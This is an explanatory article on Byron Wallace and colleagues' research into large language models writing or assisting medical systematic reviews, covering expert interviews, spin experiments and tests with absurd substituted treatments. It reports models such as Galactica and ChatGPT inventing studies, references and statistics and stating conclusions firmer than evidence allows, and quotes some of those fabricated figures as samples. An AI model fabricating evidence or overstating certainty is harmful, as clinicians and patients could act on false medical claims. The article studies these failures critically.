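# Byron Wallace on the uses and harms of large language models in medical systematic reviews

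## Medical systematic reviews and the machine-written samples of 2023

Byron Wallace is a computer scientist at Northeastern University who builds software to speed up medical systematic reviews. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question, using a method that the reviewers set and report in advance. It is the strictest form of evidence synthesis, the combining of study results. In 2023 Wallace and three colleagues, Hye Sun Yun, Iain Marshall and Thomas Trikalinos, interviewed 16 experts about what large language models could do for such reviews and what harm they could cause. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. They published their findings as *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (2023). Each expert commented on a few machine-written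 reviews, whose faults are easiest to see when compared with the procedure they imitate.

### How a systematic review works

Cochrane, an international non-profit network founded in 1993, is the largest organization that produces systematic reviews. Its *Membership dashboard* (2026) lists 9,926 members, many of them volunteers. One Cochrane review, summarized in *Taking myo-inositol as a dietary supplement during pregnancy* (2023), shows the steps in practice. Myo-inositol is a natural sugar involved in the body's response to insulin. The reviewers wanted to know whether it prevents gestational diabetes, the kind that first appears in pregnancy.

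They began with the question, which reviewers usually specify in four parts, abbreviated as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Here the population was pregnant women without existing diabetes, the intervention was myo-inositol at any dose, the comparison was a placebo, no treatment or another treatment, and the main outcome was gestational diabetes. Reviewers write the question and planned methods into a protocol before they start, because someone who knows the results can pick criteria that favour a preferred answer, even without meaning to.

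The team then searched a register of pregnancy trials, two public registries of clinical trials and the reference lists of the studies it retrieved. It also looked for unpublished work. As Cochrane Switzerland's *Systematic Reviews* explains, trials that fail to support a new treatment may never be published, so a search confined to journals would tend to make the treatment look better than it is.

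The next step was screening, in which reviewers check the studies found by the search against the criteria and discard those that do not fit. The myo-inositol team accepted only randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people to treatments at random so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. Two people independently judged each study. They also did the data extraction, copying out of each paper who took part, what treatment they received and what happened to them. Finally, they did a risk of bias assessment, a structured judgement of how far a study's design or conduct may have distorted its result.

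In the last step, synthesis, reviewers pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis if the studies are similar enough. They usually show the results in a forest plot. Cochrane's *What are systematic reviews?* explains that each study appears as a horizontal line, which is shorter when its result is more precise, and that a diamond marks the combined estimate. The myo-inositol reviewers included seven trials with 1,319 women and rated their confidence in each pooled result.

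### Why medicine relies on reviews, and why they go stale

Cochrane's logo is a forest plot of early trials of corticosteroids for women about to give birth prematurely, a treatment that few doctors were using when the logo was designed. Chalmers (2016), in *Should the Cochrane logo be accompanied by a health warning?*, wrote that the logo illustrates the harm people suffer when up-to-date reviews are not prepared. The individual trials existed, but doctors lacked their combined results. An updated Cochrane review of the treatment, described in *Antenatal corticosteroids for accelerating fetal lung maturation*, again found that the drugs reduce deaths and serious illness among newborns. Reviews can also raise doubts about a treatment, as one did for a widely used class of influenza drugs. Guideline writers rely heavily on reviews. According to Cochrane, two thirds of the World Health Organization's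 new guidelines over the past five years cite at least one Cochrane review.

A review is usually published more than two years after its protocol, according to *Chapter I* of Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), and new trials keep appearing in the meantime. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for new evidence important enough to warrant an update, such as a change of at least half in the size of the main effect or a newly reported harm. Such evidence had appeared for half of the reviews within 5.5 years of publication, for 23% within two years, and for 7% by the day of publication. Counted from the end of the literature search, only 4% had reached that point within a year, so part of the staleness came from the gap between searching and publishing.

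Systematic reviews often go years without an update. Hoffmeyer, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years*, counted 7,931 reviews in Cochrane's database in August 2020. Slightly more than half had first appeared before March 2015, and 88% of those had gone at least 5.5 years without an update. An old review may still be right, and 43 of the 100 that Shojania and colleagues followed never showed a need for updating. But a doctor cannot tell which reviews are still right without repeating the search. Some teams now run "living" reviews, with searches as often as once a month, though Cumpston and Flemyng (2024), in *Chapter IV*, warn that these need considerable resources.

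Wallace has spent his career on this bottleneck. His biography in the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) describes his work on machine learning to make synthesizing the biomedical literature more efficient. With Trikalinos and others he built Abstrackr, which learns from reviewers' decisions about some abstracts to help them screen the rest. With Marshall he built RobotReviewer, which automates part of the risk of bias assessment for clinical trials. Eight of the 16 people he and his colleagues interviewed had used Abstrackr, and three had used RobotReviewer. Wallace cautions about LLMs even though he builds such tools and has an interest in seeing automation succeed.

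### Galactica and the case for judging in context

The study was prompted by Galactica, an LLM that Meta released in November 2022. Meta had trained it on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific sources, and promoted it as able to write literature reviews. When a user of the public demonstration requested an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass, Galactica confidently described a study in human subjects which supposedly found that "the glass meal was the most effective at lowering stomach acid output". Inventing studies, references or numbers in this way is called fabrication or, often among people in the field, hallucination.

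Users posted many such outputs, and Meta closed the demonstration on 17 November, three days after it opened, as VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) recounts. The model stayed available, as The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted at the time, so researchers could still experiment with it months later.

Some people expected LLMs to synthesize knowledge on demand, while others thought them useless or dangerous. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* is a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI whose writer tried to take a middle position. The writer supported the research, wished Meta had assessed the risks more thoroughly before the release, and complained that nobody had a robust framework for weighing benefit against harm.

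Yun and colleagues answered that weighing uses against harms in general would not mean much, because both can be assessed only in a particular context. They asked, "When are LLM outputs potentially dangerous, exactly, and to whom?" The crushed-glass article illustrates their point. It shows that a model can fabricate a study, but hardly any reader would act on it. A slightly wrong figure for a plausible supplement is less striking but probably more dangerous, and only someone who knows the trials would catch it. So Yun and colleagues chose one task, the medical systematic review, and consulted the people who do it.

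### Making the 128 samples

On 23 February 2023 the team took the newest review in each of Cochrane's 37 medical topics. Some reviews appeared under several topics, and removing the duplicates left 32 titles. All of them dated from after the models' training ended, which lowered the risk that a model had been trained on the latest version. Earlier versions could still have been in the training data. The myo-inositol review, for instance, updates one from 2015.

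Each title went to three models under four arrangements:

- Galactica, with the title after the word "Title"
- Galactica again, with the title as a heading after a hash sign, because this produced references in the text more reliably
- BioMedLM, a smaller model that had learned from 16 million abstracts and 5 million full papers in biomedicine
- ChatGPT, in its version of 13 February 2023, with the request "Give me a review on" and the title

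The authors generated 128 texts, one for each of 32 titles under each of four arrangements. They kept the prompts simple because they expected doctors and health researchers to write similar ones. They conceded that more sophisticated prompts might have revealed different problems.

The wording of the prompts mattered less than the fact that none of them supplied any studies. The models had only their training to draw on. Most earlier research on the task, including some of Wallace's own, had given the program the abstracts of the relevant trials and asked for a summary. Later work has often done the same. For example, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* tests models on the same studies that the human reviewers had used.

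Yun and colleagues called their approach the "more audacious" one and gave two reasons for it. Galactica's makers had advertised this ability, and people were already using LLMs in this way. Also, someone has to search for and screen trials before giving a model the right ones, and those steps take up much of the time that automation is meant to save. A model that had absorbed the trials in training might in effect do the search itself.

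Text that a model writes from memory lacks provenance, the traceable link from a statement in a review back to the study and figure it came from. It comes with no source list, search date or screening record, so a reader can't check it as they could check a summary of ten supplied papers. Some of the experts' later complaints, above all about sources they could not trace, follow from this design and apply less to tools that work from supplied studies.

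### What the texts contained

The authors then read the outputs and sorted what they noticed into 11 concepts, counting how many times each one occurred.

| Concept | What it covers | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or short outputs | Under 100 words, only a basic introduction, or no conclusions | 111 |
| Contradictory statements | Conflicts within the text or with the human-written review | 107 |
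| Numerical values | Any statistics, such as risk ratios | 103 |
| Undesirable outputs | Texts that are not reviews, invented references, misspellings | 63 |
| Citations and references | References, footnotes or web links | 33 |
| Agreement with the human review | Similar conclusions or the same number of studies | 27 |
| Time | Years of studies or references | 25 |
| Proper names | Authors, reviewers, journals, email addresses | 23 |
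| Unimportant additions | Material unrelated to the topic | 17 |
| Repetition | Repeated sentences or references | 17 |
| Figures and tables | Captions to figures or tables | 6 |

These are counts of occurrences, so dividing them by 128 would not give the share of texts with a fault. The categories are also broad. The 63 undesirable outputs include invented references, abstracts of single trials and imitation peer-review comments. "Agreement" could be partial. In one example, the model's text and the human review both reported 22 RCTs, but the patient totals were 1,503 and 3,393 respectively. Contradictions were sometimes more serious. According to one text, mindfulness training had improved the well-being of students and junior doctors, but the human reviewers had written that its effectiveness "remains unconfirmed".

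Given the title of a review about a blood test for a heart defect in premature babies, Galactica wrote the abstract of a single study instead. The abstract described 34 babies who all had the defect, then divided them into 17 with a serious form of it and 17 without it. Galactica's text on acupuncture for overactive bladder cited the same reference both for the treatment's effectiveness and for doubts about it, introduced a systematic review, and ended before giving any results.

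Much stronger models have since replaced all three. The counts show how software performed in early 2023 and cannot be used to estimate the error rate of a review tool in late 2026.

### One sample beside the real review

ChatGPT's text on myo-inositol is harder to fault at a glance. It is laid out like a published abstract, with a journal, a year and a list of authors beginning with "Li G". Its main figure is a risk ratio of 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.92, and the text ends with a sensible call for further studies. All 16 experts found at least some of the outputs they saw basically indistinguishable from real reviews at first.

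A risk ratio is the risk of an outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. If 20 in 100 women would develop gestational diabetes without the treatment, a ratio of 0.69 means that about 14 would develop it with the treatment. The 95% confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from the limited number of participants. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so an interval entirely below 1 counts by convention as a statistically significant benefit.

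| | ChatGPT's text | The Cochrane review |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and women | 8 trials, 1,511 women | 7 trials, 1,319 women |
| Gestational diabetes, risk ratio | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.92) | 0.53 (0.31 to 0.90) |
| Preterm birth, risk ratio | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.85) | 0.35 (0.17 to 0.70) |
| High blood pressure disorders, risk ratio | None given | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.61) |
| Certainty of the evidence on diabetes | None given | Low to very low |

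ChatGPT's estimate and Cochrane's agree on the direction of the effect, but ChatGPT's effect is smaller. Cochrane's ratio would reduce the 20 cases to about 11. ChatGPT overstated the precision of its estimate. The upper end of its interval is 1.8 times the lower end, compared with 2.9 times in the human review. It also left out the reviewers' reasons for doubt, among them that the trials were small and that six of the seven took place in Italy. Because of these doubts, the reviewers state in their plain-language summary that there is not enough evidence to support giving the supplement to prevent gestational diabetes. A doctor who read only ChatGPT's version would be more confident than the trials justify.

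Checking the arithmetic would not help either, because both figures copied from a real paper and well-made inventions would pass. ChatGPT gave a P value of 0.01 for its main result. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing, and it can be recomputed from the 95% interval, which ran from 0.52 to 0.92. On a logarithmic scale a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is ln(0.92/0.52)/3.92, or about 0.146. The estimate, ln(0.69), is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives the same P value of 0.01.

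Competent human reviewers also reach different results, so disagreement with Cochrane does not by itself prove ChatGPT wrong. *Myoinositols Prevent Gestational Diabetes Mellitus and Related Complications*, a review with a search up to September 2023, pooled eight trials with 1,795 patients and found a risk ratio of 0.42. Its published criteria restricted it to women at high risk and comparisons with placebo, but allowed other forms of inositol. A reader can compare the two reviews and see what might explain the difference. ChatGPT's figure of 0.69 can't be compared this way because the text does not identify any of its eight trials.

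## What 16 review experts said in interviews

Yun and colleagues sought experts' views before anyone built a system for writing reviews, so that those views could shape its design. They emailed 40 experts and interviewed 16 of them by video call in March and April 2023. Half had worked on more than 100 systematic reviews each, and only one had worked on fewer than ten. Nine were in the United States, three in the United Kingdom, two in Australia, and one each in China and Greece. They included research methodologists, professors, doctors, five journal editors and a developer of clinical guidelines. Most had used AI tools for tasks such as screening abstracts, but only one had tried an LLM (ChatGPT) for review work.

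### How the interviews worked

Each expert commented on three machine-written texts. Two were picked at random from six that the researchers had chosen as typical of the 128. The researchers generated the third for that expert alone, from the title of a review he or she had recently worked on. Someone who has spent months on a set of trials can notice that one is missing, or that a conclusion goes further than the trials support. The experts read the texts on a project website. Yun, Marshall and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models for Medical Systematic Reviews* that the site then contained only the texts and an introduction to LLMs, so the experts did not see the researchers' own comments.

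The interviews lasted about an hour each and produced 847 minutes of recordings. The interviewers had a list of questions but skipped some and added others along the way. They asked what the expert liked most and least about a text, what errors or harms it might involve, and what an ideal system would do. Yun then began a thematic analysis by labelling passages in the transcripts by topic. The team met regularly to revise and group the labels until they agreed on a set of themes. The paper identifies the experts it quotes as P1 to P16.

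### What the experts would use a model for

All 16 experts said that the models were not ready to produce systematic reviews directly, although some of the texts had looked convincing at first glance. The discussion therefore turned to how a model might assist human reviewers.

About half of the experts would use a large language model to write a first draft. P1, an epidemiologist and doctor, pointed out that human-written reviews also go through several drafts, so having a machine write the first could save a lot of time. Nine experts thought the models could help by supplying headings and structure, especially for beginners. P12, a senior researcher, thought the first three paragraphs of Galactica's acupuncture text were a good model for someone writing their first review. The text broke off before giving any results, so only its layout was useful.

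P12 also imagined an autocomplete tool. When a writer typed the heading "Study Selection", the tool would fill in that the authors had screened the articles independently. P12 expected this to make reports more complete. The tool could also describe steps the authors never took, and a reader would have no way of knowing.

Several experts suggested using LLMs to write plain-language summaries. P5, an epidemiologist, wanted a system that could turn a 70-page report into something for the public. P5 and P7 would also compare a machine-written summary with their own draft, because a difference might reveal a slant in the writing or a missing study. This comparison is fairly safe even with an unreliable model, since the reviewers would treat a difference only as a reason to check again.

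Other suggestions concerned separate steps of the work:

| Task | What the expert had in mind |
|---|---|
| Searching | Suggest synonyms and draft a search strategy to discuss with an information specialist (P11) |
| Data extraction | Highlight where a paper gives a figure, for a person to confirm (P1) |
| Consistency | Check that a number is the same in the abstract, results and figures (P2) |
| Analysis | Write code for statistical software (P7) |
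| Language | Help authors who are not native speakers of English (P13), or bring in studies published in other languages (P10) |
| Accessibility | Describe forest plots in words (P6) |

In most of these tasks, a person can compare the output with something at hand, such as the paper or the plot, but there is nothing similar to compare with a review written from memory.

### What was wrong with the texts

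Eight experts found the texts too vague. One text was about dental problems in thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. P1 said that "none of those statements probably are wrong", but that the text did not say much. Nearly all the experts found that some texts left out important information. P4, an epidemiologist with editorial experience, described one as "like you have only written the first two paragraphs of your abstract".

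P5 complained that a text about calcium and vitamin D reported numerical results without any risk of bias assessment. Without one, a reader cannot tell a carefully run trial from one in which, say, patients knew which treatment they were getting, and may give both the same weight.

One of the main reasons the experts distrusted the texts was that they couldn't tell where the information came from. P2, a former journal editor and guideline developer, wanted to know which trial and paper each piece of data came from, so that "we can track it all the way back". Many of the references in the texts were difficult or impossible to find with a simple search. P15, a clinical researcher, worried that falsified data could be presented convincingly and thought that "even an expert can be fooled by this".

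The experts also objected to unsupported firm conclusions. ChatGPT's text on stem cells for bleeding and other damage in premature babies' brains described 16 RCTs with 1,153 babies and concluded that the treatment was safe. P7, a research methodologist, expected many people to turn straight to that conclusion, although "we really have no clue where those studies came from". The text's own account of the trials does not justify the word "safe" either. According to the text, most of the trials had a high risk of bias, and the risk ratio for adverse events was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.21). The upper end of that interval would mean about a fifth more adverse events among the treated babies.

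P3, a professor who has contributed to more than 30 reviews, read a model-generated text on a familiar topic. It included evidence that P3's team had not found and conclusions that the team had not drawn. Without a source to look up, nobody can tell whether the model fabricated the evidence or picked it up from a real study that the team had missed.

### How a faulty review could do harm

Ten experts feared misleading conclusions. The models' texts read like scientific papers, so readers may assume they are factual. P8, a researcher in evidence synthesis, noted that attaching a number to the wrong outcome is enough to mislead. If ChatGPT's text on myo-inositol had swapped its risk ratios for gestational diabetes (0.69) and preterm birth (0.39), a reader would have expected the supplement to prevent about 12 of every 20 diabetes cases instead of about 6, and both numbers would still have looked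 plausible.

P8 said that a doctor might prescribe a treatment because of a false conclusion, or a funder might refuse to pay for research because ChatGPT's output described the question as settled. P6, a doctor and researcher, suspected one text of spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results support. Human authors do this too, and P6 would have had the same suspicion about a person's work.

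Eleven experts worried about members of the public consulting LLMs directly. P4 thought this could be "more dangerous than Google", because people who search the web can at least turn to sources they know are trustworthy.

P4 and P10 also asked who would be responsible for errors. When someone finds a mistake in a published paper, the journal asks the authors to correct it. P10, a journal editor, said of machine-written reviews, "I don't understand how that would work for something like this." Cochrane and three other organizations have since answered the question for their own reviews. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes the people who produce a synthesis ultimately responsible for it, including the decision to use AI. Anna Noel-Storr was also one of the 16 interviewees. The rule does not help a patient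 who asks a chatbot directly, because the answer has no named author.

Some of the harms would affect research itself. P12, who finds writing rewarding, thought that tinkering with generated text would get in the way of original ideas. Authors might decide that the text was good enough and "perpetuate really average reviews". Four experts expected LLMs to become a large source of bad reviews. Models learn from published reviews, many of them mediocre, so they tend to reproduce those reviews' methods.

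Galactica's abstract about a blood test for a heart defect in premature babies imitated the medical literature quite well, including its flaws. P6 called it typical of "current regrettable practices in medical publishing". The abstract gave an "optimal" cut-off, the level above which the test counts as positive. At that level, the test supposedly detected 76.5% of the babies with the serious form of the defect, or 13 of 17. One baby more or fewer would change that figure by almost six percentage points, and a cut-off chosen to fit so few babies would probably do worse on new ones.

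### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The interviewers asked what would make the experts more comfortable with LLMs. Four wanted real references and assurance that the text was based on them. P1, P7 and P10 wanted specific PICO information, which lets readers judge whether the evidence applies to their patients. P15 asked for a warning banner in "blasting colors" saying that ChatGPT had written the text. As an editor, P2 would have been happier if people did the review and its analyses and the model wrote only the abstract from their results. P4 wanted to give a model a few bullet points and get back a paragraph with proper citations and the supporting passages highlighted.

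The experts also wanted people who know the subject to check every statistic and statement. P3 pointed out that if verifying every number takes too long, "the efficiency gains may not be worth it".

For example, suppose a results section with 60 figures takes a reviewer 10 hours to write by hand. A model drafts it in moments, and the reviewer spends two hours editing.

- If the draft links each figure to its source, and checking one takes 4 minutes, the checking takes 4 hours. The total is 6 hours, which saves 4.
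- If the reviewer has to hunt for each source, and this takes 12 minutes a figure, the checking takes 12 hours. The total is 14 hours, 4 more than writing by hand.

In this example, the draft saves time only if checking takes less than 8 minutes per figure. If three of the 60 figures were wrong, checking a random half would catch all three only about 12% of the time. Good provenance therefore saves time as well as making the text more trustworthy.

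Two years after the interviews, *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared generative AI tools with people on review tasks, and found little evidence that the tools saved time. In one study, human experts took 644 minutes to design a set of searches, while ChatGPT took 5 minutes and Perplexity, an AI search engine, took 57. But ChatGPT's searches missed 95% of the relevant studies and Perplexity's missed 82%, so a review team would have had to redo the work. Newer models may search much better, but a comparison of times means little unless the results are good enough to use.

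People may also skip the checking. *CoSLR* is a review tool that requires users to approve its output at set points. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly used it said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checks. They might act differently in a real review, but a required approval step achieves little if users approve the output without reading it.

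### How the authors would judge a model

From the interviews, Yun and colleagues concluded that people must stay involved to check and edit what a model writes. They suggested that software present its output as a draft. They also recommended that journals require authors to disclose any use of LLMs for drafting or for finding sources, and said that guideline developers could be open about consulting such texts. For evaluating a model, they proposed these criteria:

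- accuracy
- transparency, including an account of what the model did to produce the text
- comprehensive coverage of the relevant studies
- readability and clear structure
- details that reviewers need, such as PICO
- conclusions no firmer than the evidence allows

ChatGPT's text on myo-inositol would score well on readability but badly on transparency. An evaluation that rewarded readability above all would favour the kind of text that worried the experts most. The paper sets no pass marks, such as the share of relevant studies a model could miss and still be acceptable. The acceptable share presumably depends on the use, since an omission matters less in an outline than in a finished review.

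### How much the interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to learn what kinds of worries experts have and why. Yun and colleagues chose them over a survey because fixed questions would have constrained the answers. They used the machine-written texts to start a discussion, not to test each model in detail.

The counts are much weaker evidence. Eleven of 16 is 69%, but even with a random sample of review experts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 86%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited partly from their own professional circles, and the 24 people they emailed but did not interview may have had different views. The interviewers also asked about harms directly, so some experts may have named worries they would not have raised themselves. Because the questions varied, an expert who never mentioned a particular harm did not necessarily dismiss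 it.

The interviews cannot show how often harm occurs. The researchers did not interview anyone as a patient or watch doctors make decisions with these texts, so the fears about the public are experts' predictions about other people. The hope that generated headings would help beginners is also a prediction about other people, since 15 of the 16 experts had worked on at least ten reviews.

The eight interviewees who had used Wallace's Abstrackr may have been friendlier to automation than most reviewers, or reluctant to disappoint its makers. But experts also have a stake in work that a machine might take over, which could make them more critical of automation. The interviews provide no way to measure either effect. Still, the interviewees who were used to automation unanimously rejected machine-written reviews, so unfamiliarity with such tools is unlikely to fully explain the rejection.

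The authors acknowledged several of these limits, but replied that qualitative research commonly gives up scale for detail. They conceded that three texts per person may not have shown everything the models could do, and that the findings might not carry over to later models. Some of the complaints look temporary, since a better model or prompt could fix vagueness and unfinished abstracts. But accountability does not depend on how well the model writes, and more convincing prose would make P15's worry about fooling experts worse.

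O’Keefe, Eastaugh and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of AI use in evidence synthesis based practices*, gathered 248 concerns from 80 respondents through three events and a survey between November 2024 and June 2025. Prominent concerns included loss of skills, gaps in skills, job loss, bias, confidentiality and reliability. These only partly overlap with the concerns from the interviews. Yun and colleagues' themes do not include job loss, perhaps because their interviews centred on sample texts. O’Keefe and colleagues warn that their counts do not measure importance and may include some people twice. Twelve of their respondents completed a survey about horizon scanning, the search for emerging treatments and technologies. Ten thought AI could benefit this work, but only three expected it to improve the quality and reliability of the data.

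## Wallace's later experiments and public cautions

Giving a model the actual trial reports partly addresses the interviewed experts' complaint about untraceable sources, and it also improves the results. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested models on the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses. The models did consistently better when given the studies than when working from memory, but even with exactly the right studies, the best model scored only 3.17 out of 5.

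Wallace was already working on this problem in 2023, when he, Chantal Shaib and others tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, on summarizing, simplifying and combining trial reports. The title of their paper ends with the words "with Varying Success". GPT-3 is now only of historical interest, but Wallace and his colleagues later examined more pointed questions in two experiments. One tests what happens when a trial report exaggerates its results, and the other tests what happens when the report is absurd.

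### How spin changes a model's ratings

Spin often appears when a trial fails on its primary outcome, the main test its investigators chose in advance. The abstract may emphasize a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients who did better. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found spin in about 60% of the abstracts of such trials. Abstracts matter because paywalls often keep both doctors and software from reading the full paper.

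Yun and five colleagues, including Wallace and Marshall, reused material from a 2014 study of cancer specialists by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues. Boutron's team took 30 abstracts that contained spin, all from cancer trials with no statistically significant result on any primary outcome. They wrote a neutral version of each, within 25 words of the original length, and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A" and "comparator B". Clinicians and cancer researchers then rated the trials from 0 to 10 on several questions. Yun's team put the same questions to 22 models.

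One of the trials compared two hormonal drugs in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed, and the hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. A hazard ratio compares how fast an event happens in two groups, so these data are compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression with treatment A to a 14% higher one. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B, with results "slightly favoring treatment A". The neutral version said that treatment A "was not more effective than comparator B".

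Both versions report the same hazard ratio, so a careful reader should form much the same opinion of the drug from either. But the neutral version leaves out one favourable secondary result and adds the death rates, which were 35.4% with treatment A and 33.5% with the comparator. Some difference in ratings could therefore be reasonable, so the human experts' ratings are needed for comparison.

Yun and colleagues first asked each model whether an abstract contained spin. Average accuracy was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 58 of the 60 abstracts correct (0.97). A few models gave the same answer every time. Seven models specially trained in biomedicine averaged 0.63, about the same as general models whose weights are also public.

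Next came the rating of how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. For each model the authors fitted a linear regression:

score = b₀ + b₁ × spin

The variable "spin" is 1 for an original abstract and 0 for its neutral version. The intercept b₀ is the model's average score for the neutral abstracts, and b₁ is the number of points spin adds. If a model gave the neutral abstracts 3 on average and the originals 7, its b₁ would be 4.

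For the human experts b₁ was 0.71, so spin misled them slightly. All 22 models had a higher b₁, and their average difference was 3.38 points, almost five times the human figure. Even for the six models that had detected spin with more than 80% accuracy, spin generally raised ratings more than it did for the experts. The researchers had asked about spin and benefit in separate prompts, and the benefit prompt did not ask the models to check for spin.

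Several experts interviewed in 2023 had suggested using models to write plain-language summaries. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models explain the abstracts for a ten- or eleven-year-old, then had three models rate the treatment from the summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated treatments 2.47 points higher when the summaries came from spun abstracts, and the gap was 3.59 points for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. The gap depended much more on which model did the rating than on which had written the summary. No patients or other lay readers took part, so the experiment shows that the exaggeration survives simplification, at least when the readers are models this susceptible to spin. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models that wrote the summaries had added to the exaggeration.

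A score out of 10 is very different from a systematic review, where the adjectives in a trial's conclusion do not enter the meta-analysis. A tool that copied only the hazard ratio and its interval would get the same numbers from either version of the breast cancer abstract. Spin is more dangerous for tools that summarize what the trials' authors concluded, and when it lies in the choice of numbers, since a tool that extracts accurately from an abstract still cannot recover a result the abstract leaves out.

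### How far better prompts help

Yun and colleagues tried three remedies, all of them prompts that defined spin and advised more scepticism towards abstracts containing it. The first prompt included the correct label for whether the abstract contained spin. The second included the label the model itself had given earlier. In the third, the model had to look for spin and rate the treatment in a single answer.

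They also repeated the experiment on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, and no human experts rated the trials. The table gives the average number of points that spin added to the benefit score.

| Prompt | 30 cancer trials | 150 other trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
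| With the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Look for spin, then rate | 1.14 | Some reduction |

When the models looked for spin before rating the cancer trials, the effect fell by about two thirds, which brought them fairly close to the experts' 0.71. One of these trials tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix for precancerous changes. The spun abstract emphasized a benefit among women with mildly abnormal smear results, although the difference among all the women was not significant. GPT-4o Mini rated the addition 7 based on the spun abstract and 3 based on the neutral one. When it had to look for spin first, it gave ratings of 4 and 2.

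The results were less encouraging in the other specialties, where average detection accuracy fell to 0.60 and the models' own labels no longer helped. Correct labels still did, but a reviewer would have to supply them by judging every abstract for spin, which means doing much of the work by hand. Yun and colleagues think spin had a smaller effect in this set because GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. If it left some spin in, the two versions would be more alike, which would also make spin harder to detect.

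The remedies may also narrow the gap between the two scores without improving the model's understanding of the trial, because a model that has identified spin and been told to be sceptical can simply deduct a few points. Asking the models to state the primary outcome and its confidence interval would have tested more directly whether they had read the results.

### The age of the models

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and several versions of Llama, and far stronger models have since replaced them. This is a guess, but newer models may do better on spin, particularly those that reason at length before answering, because looking for spin first was the most effective remedy on the cancer trials.

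More recent work on spin does not settle the question. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, studied outcome switching, in which a trial report replaces or alters the planned outcome without disclosing the change. For instance, a trial might set out to measure pain severity and knee range of motion, then report only pain. They used four small open models in the 2024–25 academic year. Three models voting together were right in 90% of 2,496 cases about whether the planned and reported outcomes matched. But 79% of the pairs did not match, so a program that always answered "different" would have been right 79% of the time. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained fabrications.

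Such delays are common in medical research on language models. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which covers 11,628 reports, the models in randomized trials were a median of 21 months old. In 62% of those trials, the developer had stopped releasing new versions of the system.

### Trial reports with false treatments

The spin experiment used real trials, and the numbers in the abstracts were sound. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) went further in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* by giving models evidence that nobody should believe. Wallace and Shaib are among the paper's seven authors.

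They started from 203 questions in MedEvidence, a test set built from Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, and comes with the trial reports that the reviewers used. The authors had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment throughout the question and the reports, and leave everything else unchanged. There were four kinds of replacement:

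- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real but different medical treatment, such as penicillin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a poison or illicit drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

Four versions of 203 questions would make 812 cases. GPT-5-mini refused to write three of those with poisons, which left 809.

The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". The authors calculated the "uncertain" rate, which is the share of cases in which a model chose that answer, and the evidence adherence rate, which is the share in which it gave the answer that was correct for the original treatment. Suppose the trials found lower blood pressure with the drug amlodipine than with a placebo, and the altered reports credit the same result to heroin. A model that answers "lower" has adhered to the evidence, so a high adherence rate is not always good.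 The adherence rate also needs to be compared with a baseline, since "no difference" was the correct answer to 46% of the original questions and a model that always gave that answer would score 46%.

Without trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the false treatments than for the real ones, so they had some relevant knowledge. When given the reports, they answered nearly the same way for the false treatments as for the original ones, whether the replacement was a poison, an object or a made-up word. Asking the models to answer as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer changed nothing. Asking them to be sceptical had some effect, but for every model the "uncertain" rate was on average less than 13 percentage points higher with false treatments than with real ones.

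The nine models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Llama 4 Maverick, two versions of OLMo 3, Qwen2.5 and HuatuoGPT-o1, which has extra medical training. Some, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are newer than any in the spin experiment, but none were among the largest commercial models of the time. Neither size nor medical training made a clear difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was about as unlikely to express doubt as the version with 8 billion.

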